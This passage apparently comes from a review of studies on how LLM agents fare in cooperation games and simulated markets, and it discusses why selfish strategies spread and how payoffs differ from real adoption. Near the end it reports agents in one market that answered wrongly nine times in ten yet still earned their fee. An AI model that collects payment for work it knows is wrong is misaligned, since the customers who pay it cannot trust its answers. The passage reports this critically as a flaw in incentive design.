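The kind of game probably explains much of this. In a repeated two-player game, players can retaliate directly against a partner who defects. In a large anonymous group, players know only how many others cooperated in the last round, so anyone who retaliates also punishes the cooperators. Willis and colleagues' results support this explanation, since Selfish users did better in larger groups even though the population size and copying rule stayed the same. The explanation is incomplete, however, because Collective users fell to 18 per cent even in groups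 of four in the collective risk game. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the selection rule or population size also contributed, and no one has yet varied these separately.

Neither result applies directly to deployed models, because the researchers chose what counted as success. A deployed model spreads when people adopt it, which may have little to do with points in a game. Tewolde and colleagues leave the price of using a model out of their payoffs, although Qwen3-30B, which lost share under contracts, was the cheapest of the six. Willis and colleagues leave out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, agents that answered wrongly nine times in ten still earned their fee, which could happen in practice only where customers cannot or do not check the answers.
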